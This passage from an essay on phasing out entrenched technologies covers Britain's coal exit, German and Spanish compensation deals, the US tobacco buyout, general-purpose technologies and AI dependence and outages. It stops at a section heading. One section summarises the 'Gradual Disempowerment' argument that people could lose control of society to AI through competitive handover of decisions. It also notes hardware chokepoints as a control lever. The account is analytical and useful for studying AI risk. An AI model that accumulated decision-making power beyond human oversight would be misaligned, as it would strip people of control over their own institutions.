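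Some of the coal power also moved abroad. Net imports rose from 2% of British electricity use in 2005–2012 to 5% in 2013–2017. Wilson and Staffell point out that some of these imports came from the Netherlands, where coal use had risen by 40% and generators paid a fifth of the British carbon price. The effect on emissions was probably small. Leroutier cites an estimate that extra imports from France and the Netherlands offset 0.9% of Britain's emissions reduction between 2015 and 2018.

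### What other countries could copy

Other countries can easily copy a carbon tax, but its effect depends on the power stations they already have. Wilson and Staffell compared coal generation in 30 countries in 2015 with the extra power their existing gas stations could have produced. About 20% of the world's coal power could have switched to gas, which would have cut global emissions by around 3%. The United States and Russia could have replaced 40–50% of their coal power, and China and India only 6–12%. Poland and Japan had no spare gas capacity, so in the short term a carbon price there would have acted only as a tax on electricity.

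In 2016 Germany's gas-fired power stations produced 18% of what they could have at full output, while those burning lignite, a very polluting brown coal, produced 74%. Running the gas-fired stations at 80% could have replaced all of Germany's hard coal power and about 40% of its lignite power. But Germany mines its own lignite and imports nearly all its gas. Wilson and Staffell's case for switching Germany from coal to gas relied partly on spare capacity in the Nord Stream pipeline from Russia, which stopped delivering gas in 2022.

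Other British advantages are harder to reproduce. The coal stations were old, electricity demand was falling, and limited connections to other countries' grids made it difficult to replace British coal power with foreign coal power. Asia's coal stations are newer, so their owners would lose more by closing them, and they serve growing economies, so governments have less spare power to call on.

Solar power and batteries are now cheap enough, as they were not in 2013, to provide some of the power that gas provided in Britain, so a country starting today may not need a fleet of idle gas stations. It would still need a reason to turn its coal stations off, such as a tax high enough to change the order in which stations run, or a closing date that owners believe.

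## Paying the firms, workers and regions that lose from a phase-out

Britain closed its last coal stations with little resistance because most of its miners had lost their jobs decades earlier. In countries that still have working mines or profitable coal stations, some people have a lot to lose from a phase-out. Governments there can overrule them, wait for them to give up, or pay them.

A phase-out that benefits a country overall can still be blocked by the people who lose from it. Suppose closing a mine costs 2,000 miners €50,000 each, or €100 million in total, and gives 50 million other people cleaner air worth €4 each, or €200 million. The miners will fight hard to stop it, and hardly anyone will campaign for €4. If each of the 50 million paid €2 to compensate the miners, the miners would lose nothing and everyone else would still gain €2.

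Elections can make the problem worse, because angry voters are more likely to unseat a party's candidate if they live in the same district than if the same number are spread across a country. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) describes how voters living near wind farms in Ontario turned against the provincial government, which then weakened a policy that the overwhelming majority of Ontarians supported.

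Governments can compensate owners for lost profits or assets, workers for lost wages, and regions for lost jobs and tax revenue. They can also delay the phase-out. If a power station earns €100 million a year, a five-year delay is worth €500 million to its owner. That sum never appears in a government budget, because the burden of the delay falls on the people harmed by the pollution. But the delay also gives older workers time to reach retirement and other companies time to build replacements.

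### Germany's settlement for lignite

Germany used all four. In 2018 it appointed a panel from across politics, business and society, which proposed ending coal power by 2038. Parliament passed the laws in 2020.

| Recipient | Payment |
|---|---|
| RWE, for lignite plants in the west | €2.6 billion |
| LEAG, for lignite plants in the east | Up to €1.75 billion |
| Owners of hard-coal and small lignite plants | Set by auction |
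| Older workers who lose their jobs | Income support until retirement, up to about €5 billion |
| Mining regions | Up to €40 billion by 2038 |

The regions were promised far more money than the owners. The regions' money pays for projects such as railways, research institutes and relocated government offices, which may help a region without employing its former miners.

Germany considered cheaper methods, including a minimum carbon price like Britain's. According to *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024), it argued that too low a price would close the plants late, and too high a price might close many of them suddenly. The European Commission was involved because EU governments need its approval for aid that could distort competition.

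The government negotiated with the lignite companies because RWE and LEAG owned about 90% of the capacity, too much for a competitive auction. Each plant also depends on a nearby mine, so the closing dates have to fit the mining plans. However, *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts* (2024) points out that in a negotiation the owner knows more than the government about what closure will cost and has a reason to exaggerate.

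Germany's first estimate of the companies' lost profits assumed that the plants would otherwise run for another 48 to 70 years. The European Commission doubted this and opened an investigation in 2021. Greenpeace told it that more realistic assumptions would cut the two companies' compensation from about €4.4 billion to at most €343 million.

In December 2022 Germany submitted a new calculation for RWE. It covered eight units closing between 2021 and early 2025, and counted their lost profits only until the end of 2026. In present value, these profits came to €2.2 billion, while the €2.6 billion payment was worth only €1.7 billion because Germany would pay it in instalments until 2029. The Commission disregarded the profits claimed for 2026. That left €2 billion, still more than the payment was worth, and the Commission approved the payment in December 2023.

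The sum stayed the same, but its justification changed completely. In between, Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas supplies, and the average wholesale price of German electricity rose from €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235 in 2022. The new calculation is reasonable evidence that RWE gave up more than it received, but poor evidence that €2.6 billion was a sensible price when the two sides agreed on it, since neither could have expected the crisis.

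Germany probably didn't have to pay compensation. The European Commission concluded that German law did not require it, partly because RWE would have written off 14 of its 16 units by the time they closed. The Commission cited a 2009 German court ruling against an egg producer who objected to stricter welfare rules for hens. The court held that investors are not entitled to recover their money before a new law applies to them.

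Germany's nuclear companies had a better claim because the law had guaranteed them the right to generate a certain amount of power. In 2016 the constitutional court held that breaking this guarantee entitled them to compensation. A government that guarantees an industry's future may therefore have to pay more to phase it out later.

In return for the money, RWE gave up its right to sue. It had said it would challenge a forced closure in court, and the case could have taken years even if RWE lost.

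### Whether the plants would have closed anyway

Environmental groups told the European Commission that rising carbon prices would have closed many lignite plants without any payment. The Commission replied that the plants were profitable and that RWE would probably have kept running them.

Critics were probably right about the later years, and the Commission about the years just after 2021. In October 2022 RWE agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038, without extra compensation. The deal let it run two older units for 15 more months while electricity was expensive, but it gave up more than eight years of output from about 3 gigawatts of its best capacity. This suggests that RWE expected little profit from lignite in the 2030s. The average price of an EU carbon permit had more than tripled in two years, to €81.

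LEAG's settlement deals with this uncertainty better. One part covers the fixed costs of early closure, including supporting workers and restoring the mines. The other covers lost profits, which the state will calculate only when each plant closes, using an agreed formula, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. The fixed part is about €1.2 billion and the conditional part is up to €550 million, nordot's *EU green-lights German government compensation for coal phase-out* reports. If lignite is losing money when the plants close, taxpayers should owe LEAG less.

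In Germany, owners of hard coal plants bid the amount they would accept to stop burning coal. In the first auction, in 2020, the owners of eleven plants won about €317 million, or roughly €66,000 per megawatt. Ember's *German State Awards €317 Million To Loss-Making Coal Plants* (2020) found that the seven largest plants had lost more than €200 million over the previous two years.

A plant that loses money today still has some value if prices might rise, so paying its owner to close it is not necessarily a waste. Owners who sold in 2020 probably regretted it. Prices soon rose enormously, and several plants that had won auctions had to return to the market to secure the electricity supply, according to Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal*.

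Auctions also need enough bidders. In the second round, the highest winning bid was well below the legal maximum, according to *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German grid regulator. In the third, owners offered 2,133 megawatts when the government wanted 2,481, so every bidder won. The average price was about €103,000 per megawatt and the highest was €155,000, according to the regulator's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). Some of the price increase over the first round may reflect which plants were left.

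The auctions ended in 2023, after the owners of more than 40 plants with a combined capacity of over 10 gigawatts had agreed to stop burning coal, Clean Energy Wire reports. The regulator can now order further closures without compensation, starting with the oldest plants, if it gives two and a half years' notice. It hasn't needed to, because enough owners have left voluntarily to put Germany below the capacity allowed for 2029, according to Collins and Wettengel (2026) in *German regulator says no new coal operation bans needed*.

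This suggests that Germany could have paid for fewer closures if it had waited, and that owners don't necessarily hold out once a government has made clear that it won't pay any more.

### The Spanish miners' agreement

Spain's 2018 coal settlement paid workers and mining areas. A 2010 EU decision allowed state aid to uncompetitive coal mines only if they closed by the end of 2018. A Socialist government took office that June and negotiated with unions and mining companies for six weeks. In October, the government, unions and companies agreed to close 28 mines by the end of 2019.

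About 1,677 miners and subcontractors stood to lose their jobs. Miners over 48, or with 25 years' service, could retire early. Younger ones got €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for every year worked, and access to retraining. The government promised €250 million in support and investment between 2019 and 2027, including money for new businesses and restoring the land.

Bolet and colleagues studied how voters reacted in the general election of April 2019. They compared 108 mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces, using difference-in-differences. If the Socialist vote rose by 5 percentage points in ordinary municipalities and 6.8 in mining ones, for example, they would attribute the extra 1.8 points to the agreement. This assumes that the vote would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the agreement. The assumption is plausible because the gap between the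 groups had been fairly constant in the four elections from 2008 to 2016.

The actual estimate was also 1.8 points, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. An earlier study found that the governing party lost 1.6 points in Spanish municipalities that lost jobs to offshoring, so even no change would have been a good result for a government closing mines.

Socialist gains weren't larger where miners made up more of the population, so payments to individual miners probably don't explain them. The gains were larger in Asturias, where 31% of mining workers belonged to unions, than in León and Teruel, where about 20% did. Unions had held local meetings to explain the deal, and coal union representatives endorsed the Socialists shortly before the vote. But the comparison covers only three provinces, and Asturias may differ from the other two in many ways besides its unions.

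The election also came before the mines were due to close and before the government had spent most of the money. The study therefore measured how people responded to a promise, and they might have responded less favorably to what the government actually delivered.

Conditions in Spain were also favourable. The coal industry was tiny and about to lose the subsidies it depended on, so unions and companies had little bargaining power. Bolet and colleagues expect agreements like this to be harder where the industry is large or the government is short of money. Coal supplied only 14.3% of Spain's electricity in 2018 and 2.8% by 2022, according to Real Instituto Elcano's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*.

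### The American tobacco buyout

Since the 1930s the US government had supported the price of tobacco and limited how much of it farmers could sell. The right to sell a given amount, called a quota, belonged to the owners of particular farms. By 2004 many of those owners had stopped growing tobacco and rented their quotas to people who grew it.

That year Congress abolished the quotas and price supports. It offered quota owners $7 per pound of quota and growers $3 per pound they grew, based on 2002 quota levels and paid over ten years, but it offered hired farmworkers nothing. A grower who owned the quota for her 10,000 pounds received $100,000. If she had rented the quota from a neighbour, she received $30,000 and the neighbour $70,000.

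The buyout cost about $10 billion. Tobacco manufacturers and importers paid for it through a charge based on their market share, and they probably passed much of the cost on to smokers.

It ended a farm programme and left everyone free to keep growing tobacco. Production fell by more than a quarter in 2005, then recovered most of the loss by 2009, partly because American tobacco became cheaper and easier to export without price supports. The number of farms growing tobacco fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to about 16,000 in 2007, which means much of the crop moved to larger farms.

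The buyout is therefore good evidence that payment can end a privilege people have held for generations, but it does not show that such payments reduce smoking. It may have helped reduce smoking indirectly. Senators had tried to combine the buyout with federal regulation of cigarettes, but Congress passed the buyout alone in 2004 and the regulation only in 2009. By then growers had no quotas left to defend, though it is hard to know how much difference this made.

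### When paying is worth it

An example shows when a government should pay and when it shouldn't. Suppose a coal station makes €150 million in profit and does €400 million of harm to everyone else each year. The owner will close it today for €600 million, or four years' profit. For simplicity, ignore interest and assume that clean power can replace the station without raising prices.

| Without the payment, the station would have closed | Harm prevented by paying | Public's gain after paying €600 million |
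|---|---|---|
| After four years | €1.6 billion | €1 billion |
| After two years, following a court case | €800 million | €200 million |
| After one year, because it was losing customers | €400 million | −€200 million |

Payment is worthwhile if it brings the closure forward by more than 18 months. In the second case, compensating the owner is worthwhile even though he has no legal right to compensation, because he can delay the closure. In the third, the public would do better to wait. The government's main difficulty is that the owner has a strong incentive to claim that the first case applies.

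The table leaves out the payment's effect on other owners. If they keep their own stations open in the hope of being paid too, each extra year at a similar station costs the public another €400 million. Two and a half such years would cancel the €1 billion gain in the first case. Two local energy companies made a similar argument to the European Commission, claiming that RWE's plants would have left the grid long before if the company hadn't expected compensation.

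A government can reduce the problem by announcing that payments will fall and then stop, as Germany did for hard coal. This works only if owners believe the government will follow through. A government can also pay only for costs it can check, as the Multilateral Fund tried to do when paying to replace CFCs.

Owners might also invest in order to claim more. A company that expects compensation for unrecovered costs has less reason to avoid building a plant that the government may soon want to close. RWE opened two large lignite units in 2012, and by its own figures about €570 million of their cost would still have been on its books in 2030. A legal study for the German environment ministry argued that investments made after 2010 deserved no special protection, because the government had by then signalled a much smaller role for fossil fuels. Congress also set a cut-off in the tobacco buyout,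 basing payments on quota levels from two years earlier so that it was pointless to acquire more production in order to be paid for it.

Another objection is that the money reaches owners before workers. Owners are few, have lawyers and can show accounts, while a worker's losses may last for decades and are harder to calculate. In Britain's coalfields, redundancy payments did little to replace the lost jobs. Germany's settlement with RWE was a single sum, so critics couldn't tell how much was meant to cover each kind of loss. A government can address this objection by paying workers directly, as Germany also does, or by making the owner's money conditional on what happens to its staff.

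Surveys reviewed by Bolet and colleagues suggest that people in coal regions prefer spending that benefits the whole community to payments for affected workers alone. Other research finds that cash is more likely than public investment to be seen as a bribe. But a new business park does little for a 55-year-old miner who needs an income next month, so a region probably needs both community investment and payments to workers.

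The objection in principle to compensating polluters is that they should pay for the damage they do, and here the public pays them to stop. The European Commission rejected this objection on narrow grounds, saying that the polluter-pays principle covers the cost of dealing with pollution and that RWE's payment covered only losses caused by closing early.

Health campaigners had argued that Germany should subtract the health costs of pollution from the lost profits. In the example above, that would leave nothing to compensate, because a station that paid for the €400 million of harm it does each year would lose €250 million. This seems fair, but the owner can still delay closure, and the delay harms the people breathing the smoke. Charging the industry for the buyout, as Congress did with tobacco, is fairer than using general taxes. Germany could, for instance, have charged the coal plants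 that stayed open to pay for those that closed first.

### When people believe the promise

Payments spread over many years work only if people expect to receive them. Spanish negotiators told Bolet and colleagues that the government won their trust by being open about its plan to close the mines quickly, even though they thought the closures were too fast. The negotiators had helped make the deal, so they had some reason to praise it. The government also put the agreement into law within three months, which made it harder for a later government to abandon.

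Owners also have to believe in the closing date, and Germany's record on this is mixed. RWE's chief executive said in August 2026 that the company would keep to its 2030 coal exit because its contract was clear, according to trend.at's *Deutsche RWE hält an Kohleausstieg 2030 fest* (2026). But the contract lets the government keep the three newest units in reserve until the end of 2033.

The government has been less consistent. It was due to publish a review of the coal exit in August 2026 but postponed it to 2027, which led to expectations that some plants would run longer (The Express Tribune, *Germany may continue to run some coal plants*, 2026). A month later it was considering ending coal power nationally as early as 2035, three years ahead of schedule (Moravanský, *Německá vláda plánuje dřívější odklon od uhlí*, 2026).

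In November the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, where RWE's plants are, questioned whether the state could do without coal after 2030, citing a lack of replacements. *NRW state premier casts doubt on 2030 coal exit in Rhineland* (Amelang, 2026) reports that Germany had repeatedly delayed its auctions for new backup power stations and had only just completed the first. The winning stations, all gas-fired, have until 2031 to start operating, a year after RWE is due to stop using lignite. The head of the government's expert panel warned that the state could run into problems in the winters of 2031 and 2032.

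## One hazardous product compared with a technology used for everything

Both sides of the argument over coal in North Rhine-Westphalia assume that people there will still have electricity in 2031, but they disagree about what will generate it. In the earlier cases, too, people removed an ingredient and kept the service it helped to provide. Cars ran without lead, refrigerators worked without CFCs, and Britain still had electricity without coal.

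Societies rarely give up the service itself for long. During the 1973 oil crisis, West Germany banned most private driving on four Sundays and then lifted the ban. A permanent ban would have required moving homes, jobs and shops closer together, which takes decades.

The same thing can count as an ingredient or a service, depending on where one draws the line. Coal is an ingredient of electricity, which is itself an ingredient of lighting. Without electricity, a household could still light its rooms with candles, but it could not run a computer. How much people lose by giving something up therefore depends on how many things they do with it and how many of those they could do another way.

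### What makes a technology general-purpose

In the 1990s the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term general-purpose technology for inventions such as electricity. *General Purpose Technologies* (Rousseau and Jovanovic, 2004) uses three criteria: the technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions.

Electricity meets all three. It began with a few uses, such as the telegraph, and later replaced gas lighting and powered streetcars. As engineers got better at generating and transmitting it, more industries could afford it. It also changed how people designed other things. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine, so the machines that used the most power had to be near the shaft. Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could arrange the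 machines in the order of the work. According to Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey's *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, this helped make Ford's assembly line possible.

Bekar and colleagues add that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes. This rules out the felt-tip pen, which people use in almost every line of work but could replace with a pencil. In *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (2023), Cave, Waterson and Battisti object that almost every general-purpose technology has substitutes of some kind. In the 1930s, for example, British gas and electricity companies competed hard for household customers.

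Both can be right, because a general-purpose technology can have substitutes in many of its uses and still have none overall. Gas was a good substitute for electricity in cooking and heating, but not for powering a radio.

### Why leaving gets more expensive

Many factory owners first adopted electricity by replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor and keeping the shaft and belts. An owner who regretted this could buy another steam engine. Thirty years later, the same owner might have had a motor on every machine and a building designed around them, and the local engine maker might have closed.

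Bekar and colleagues suggest imagining that electricity disappeared and everyone switched to the next best option. Semaphore and fast mail could partly replace telephones, but nothing could replace the internet, electron microscopes or most of biotechnology. They propose counting the technologies that would be lost as a rough measure of how general-purpose electricity has become.

The cost of giving up a technology can grow over time, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a technology starts with ten uses, and going back to the older method would cost $1 million a year in each, or $10 million in total. Thirty years later, most suppliers of the older methods have closed, so going back would cost $3 million a year in each of those uses. Inventors have also found 40 new uses, each worth $2 million a year, that never had an older method. Giving up the technology would now cost $110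 million a year, eleven times as much as at the start.

Dependence in this example grew without anyone having to choose it. Each inventor added one useful thing, and each supplier closed because it had lost its customers. Collingridge's control cost rises in this way, and it can keep rising long after everyone has adopted the technology. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with CFCs, as manufacturers spent four decades finding new uses for them.

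The cost also depends on how much people have rebuilt around the technology. Bekar and colleagues count lasers as a general-purpose technology, since shops, hospitals and observatories all use them, but say that lasers fitted into the existing economy without major changes to its structure. A shop that lost its laser scanners could use cameras or type in the prices, but the owners of a fibre-optic network would find lasers much harder to replace.

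### Finding substitutes one use at a time

Each use of electricity has its own requirements, so somebody has to find, test and pay for a replacement for each one. A good replacement for electric heating, for example, does not help replace electric motors.

Suppose each use of a product has a 95% chance of getting an acceptable substitute within ten years, and that success in one use doesn't affect the others. If the product has six uses, the chance that all of them get a substitute is about 74%. If it has a hundred, about 95 of them should get one, but the chance that all of them do is under 1%. A complete ban on the product with a hundred uses would almost certainly leave somebody without an acceptable substitute.

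In practice, a product's uses aren't independent, so one substitute can make several of them easier to eliminate. A better battery can replace both petrol in cars and gas turbines on the grid. Even so, when a product has many uses, a government can more realistically promise to eliminate most of them by a given date than all of them.

The table compares four of the cases on the features that seem to matter most. The cost shares are rough.

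| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | British coal power | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | One main use, raising octane | About half a dozen groups | One, generating electricity | Thousands, from steelmaking to flying |
| Producers | A few makers of the additive | A small number of chemical companies | A few power companies | Thousands of companies and many governments |
| Share of the user's costs | A few per cent of the price of petrol at most | Under 1% of the price of a refrigerator | Very roughly an eighth of the retail price of coal-fired electricity in 2016 | Energy of all kinds takes roughly 5–10% of household spending in rich countries |
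| Life of equipment | 10 to 20 years for a car, decades for a refinery | Weeks for a spray can, 15 years or more for a refrigerator | 40 years or more | 15 years for a boiler, 40 or more for a power station |
| Drop-in substitute | Yes for most cars, no for many aircraft | Yes for most sprays, rarely for cooling equipment | Yes for users, because gas stations supplied the same grid | Rarely |

Coal power stations last a long time, but Britain replaced most of their output within a few years because a kettle works equally well on electricity from coal, gas or wind. The grid separates electricity users from producers, so a change on one side requires almost nothing on the other. Similarly, when refiners removed lead from petrol, most cars could take the new fuel from petrol stations into their existing tanks. A refrigerator can't switch gases as easily, because engineers design its compressor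 for a particular gas.

The table is more useful for estimating the cost of a phase-out than for predicting its timing. Leaded petrol looks like the easiest case in almost every row, yet it stayed in use for a century.

### Has anyone reversed a general-purpose technology?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said in an interview in Heuer (2024), *AI and society*, that in general technology "has never been contained". His idea of containment includes being able to shut a technology down at any stage (Suleyman, 2023, *Technology’s unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?*). He counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, all of which spread around the world, according to a review of his book in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

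Bekar and colleagues note that, among those technologies, the three-masted sailing ship has almost disappeared and the classic Victorian steam engine survives only in specialised niches. But people kept the services they provided, in improved form, because steamships took over the sailing ship's cargo and turbines and electric motors took over the steam engine's work.

The claim is also partly true by definition. If a technology counts as general-purpose only while it has no close substitutes, then no general-purpose technology can be easy to replace.

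Older fuels are an even weaker case, because most have lost market share without disappearing. A fuel's share can fall simply because other sources grew faster. Coal supplied around half of the world's energy in the early twentieth century and supplies about a quarter now, but people burn several times as much of it. Wood and other traditional plant fuels supplied nearly all of the world's energy in 1800 and supply well under a tenth now, but people burn more of them too.

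The best candidate for a real reversal is the wheel. The historian Richard Bulliet found that wheels disappeared from the Middle East between about 200 and 500 AD and did not return to most of the region until after 1800, according to Columbia News' *Professor’s Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels*. This was mainly a change in transport. People still moved goods, but they switched from carts to camels to save money. Camels were stronger than oxen and ate desert plants that cost their owners nothing.

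Greece lost a service, writing, when its Bronze Age palaces collapsed around 1200 BC. The palaces' script, Linear B, went out of use, and Greeks seem to have had no writing for about four centuries. Nobody chose to give it up, and writing was less entrenched then than it is today, since a small number of palace scribes had used it, mostly for keeping accounts.

Modern governments and companies have deliberately abandoned some large technologies, but none of them was general-purpose:

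- Italians voted against state support for nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and the country closed its last reactors in 1990. It has since imported a lot of electricity, some of it from French reactors.
- Germany got nearly 30% of its electricity from nuclear power in 2000 and closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Renewables, coal, gas and imports all helped to fill the gap.
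- British Airways and Air France retired Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in 2003. Passengers did lose a service, because a flight from London to New York went from about three and a half hours back to seven or eight. But very few people had ever been able to afford it.

The two nuclear phase-outs are still impressive. Germany gave up a major, working source of power, mainly because many voters considered it dangerous. It could do so because its grid had other sources, as Britain's did when it closed its coal stations.

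According to the essay *muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, regulation made new nuclear plants uneconomical in the United States while the rest of the economy kept growing. The essay overstates this as 45 years without new plants, since utilities finished dozens of reactors that were already under construction in 1978. Regulation stopped the technology from spreading but left most existing plants running, and nuclear power still supplies almost a fifth of American electricity.

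Other lists of technological restraint have the same limitation. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) collects dozens of cases, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* adds geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. These cases are good evidence that governments and scientists can turn down something valuable, but in nearly all of them people stopped before anyone depended on the technology. The closest to a general-purpose technology is OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network that the Soviet government never built.

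Verfassungsblog also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, which did begin after guns were widely used. Historians dispute how complete it was, since the authorities kept guns and licensed gunsmiths. In any case, a gun has few uses, and Japan was at peace for most of that time.

There seems to be no clear case of a society deliberately withdrawing a widely adopted general-purpose technology without a substitute for its main uses. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there have been only a couple of dozen such technologies and hardly anyone has had a good reason to try. Nobody has shown, for example, that electricity is so dangerous that people would be better off without it. We can therefore learn a lot from the record about how expensive withdrawal would be, but much less about whether a government could manage it if the danger were great enough.

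Partial withdrawal has happened more often. In *Technologies in Decline*, Koretsky and Stegmaier distinguish bans on particular substances or products from attempts to end whole systems, and point out that a declining technology often survives where it is hardest to replace. For example, public health agencies still use the pesticide DDT against disease-carrying insects. Koretsky and Stegmaier also warn that decline can reverse, as when countries return to coal.

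### Control through a narrow input

The best counter-argument is that a technology with thousands of uses can still depend on a few suppliers. Regulators can change how a country generates electricity by dealing with the owners of its power stations, without dealing with everyone who uses the electricity.

*muddling along is more likely than dystopia* applies this to AI, where only one or a few firms can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain. Suleyman, though pessimistic, also proposes using hardware chokepoints, mainly to slow development and give regulators more time.

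How quickly such a control works depends on how long the input lasts. Ending CFC production would have emptied shops of CFC sprays within months, but airlines used old stocks of halon for decades. If the input is a machine that lasts five years, and buyers replace a fifth of their machines each year, 60% will still be working two years after production stops, and owners can make them last longer by using them carefully.

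A narrow input also gives regulators power over supply, but it doesn't give users an alternative. If regulators cut it off suddenly, every use stops at once, including those with no substitute. Such a chokepoint is therefore better suited to slowing a technology's growth, or changing how suppliers make it, than to withdrawing it.

A limit that tightens gradually avoids some of this. As the input gets scarcer, its price rises and the users who can most easily do without it stop buying it first, so regulators don't need to know in advance which uses have substitutes. The Montreal Protocol's national limits worked partly this way. But the last of the supply goes to whoever can pay the most, and a hospital may lose out to an advertising company. The Protocol's members dealt with that by judging essential uses separately.

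## Dependence on AI since 2022 and what interruptions have shown

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT and its competitors run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions and write prose and computer code. Many also work as agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision.

No government has yet withdrawn an AI system that a whole economy relies on. But technical faults, suppliers and regulators have interrupted AI services for hours or weeks at a time. These interruptions give some idea of what people would lose if such a system were withdrawn.

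### How people could lose influence

Some possible harms from AI would be sudden and obvious, such as a large cyberattack. A slower one looks more like the diffuse harms of lead and CFCs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

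1. Economies, cultures and governments now give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting, and also without trying, because none of them can function without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the economy or a government already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
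5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can lobby for laws that help it replace more.
6. If this continues everywhere, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

A government that relies on income tax needs citizens who are healthy, educated and willing to work. If it could rely on taxes from AI companies instead, it could neglect most of its citizens and still fund itself. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI, since a firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that doesn't. Each decision handed over takes a tiny amount of influence from the public and benefits the firm.

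Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe with no serious opposition. He expects people to organise against AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, and expects countries to diverge.

The possibility of organised resistance to AI is a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable, but it would probably have to come early. Strikes work while employers need the strikers. Britain's miners organised, but they lost because the country could maintain its electricity supply without most of them.

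The first step is also open to doubt, because anyone who thinks a rich minority already decides most policy will think the public has less influence to lose.

People might also keep their influence by owning AI companies or taxing them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people well off, but expect them to make a shrinking share of the decisions, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the danger is closer to the familiar one of a few people having too much power. Kulveit and colleagues think obedient AI would not be enough to preserve people's influence, because competition would still push owners to hand over decisions they would rather keep.

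### Wide use and use that cannot stop

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023. By early 2026 it had more than 900 million, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, and in September OpenAI reported 1.2 billion. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has announced that Tata Consultancy Services will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and that DXC, another technology company, will build it into systems that banks and airlines rely on. Technology companies have also borrowed and spent heavily on data centres, so their owners and lenders would lose money if AI use fell.

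These figures measure how widely people use AI, but not how much they depend on it. A student who asks ChatGPT to polish an email could do without it indefinitely. A programmer with a deadline might manage for a day. A company whose software sends every customer's question to a model would have trouble within minutes. The student and the programmer each add one to the count of weekly users, which may leave out the company's customers.

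Reliability records give a rough idea of how much AI use can be interrupted. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, which draws on the companies' own figures, ChatGPT was unavailable for just under eight hours over the 90 days to early September 2026, and Claude's chat service for about 13. Businesses usually connect their software to a model through an API. OpenAI's API was available 99.94% of the time (about 78 minutes of interruption) and Anthropic's 99.5% (about 11 hours). Telephone companies have traditionally aimed for 99.999%, which would allow less than a minute and a half of interruption over the same period.

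So companies either have a backup for Claude or use it for little that can't stop for an hour. Interruptions probably lasted somewhat longer than these figures imply. For example, OpenAI reported 100% availability for its programming agent, Codex, over a period that included an incident affecting four Codex components.

### What happened during outages

The table lists some of the main interruptions. Gemini is Google's model and Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI.

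| What stopped | Length | Who lost access | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, April 2023 | About four weeks | People in Italy | Other chatbots and programming tools |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Several days | ChatGPT users | GPT-5, its replacement |
| ChatGPT, 3 February 2026 | Several hours | Users in several regions | Other companies' chatbots |
| Claude, 28 April 2026 | 78 minutes | Chat users and some businesses | Other companies' chatbots |
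| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 19 days | All customers | Anthropic's other models and competitors' |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 3 September 2026 | Two to three hours for ChatGPT and Claude | Users of all three | Gemini |

Nobody knows how many people each outage affected, because most people who lose a service never report it. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints, received over 12,000 reports within about half an hour in February, according to DQINDIA's *ChatGPT outage resolved as OpenAI stabilises global services* (2026). Downdetector received roughly 68,000 reports about ChatGPT on 2 December 2025.

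eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates* reports that Gemini and Claude saw only minor increases in traffic during one ChatGPT outage. Most users seem to have waited, which makes sense if an outage lasts an hour or two and the work isn't urgent.

Some interruptions stopped only part of a service. On 15 April 2026, programmers already logged in to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could keep working while others couldn't log in, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026). On 28 April, Claude.ai was unavailable and some requests from businesses' own software failed, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026).

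As people leave more work to agents, an outage of the same length will cause greater losses. A chatbot failure at night doesn't affect a user who is asleep, but an agent that should have worked until morning may stop after ten minutes. Outlook Business' *Claude users reported problems across Chat, Code, the app and API* quotes a user who expected this.

The September outage also showed that paying for a second service may not help, because ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all failing that afternoon. The programming tool Cursor, which relies on other companies' models, went down too. Many people blamed a Microsoft data centre, but Notebookcheck found no official record of a fault there. Customers can't easily tell which services share equipment, so they may have fewer independent alternatives than they think.

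### Nineteen days without Fable 5

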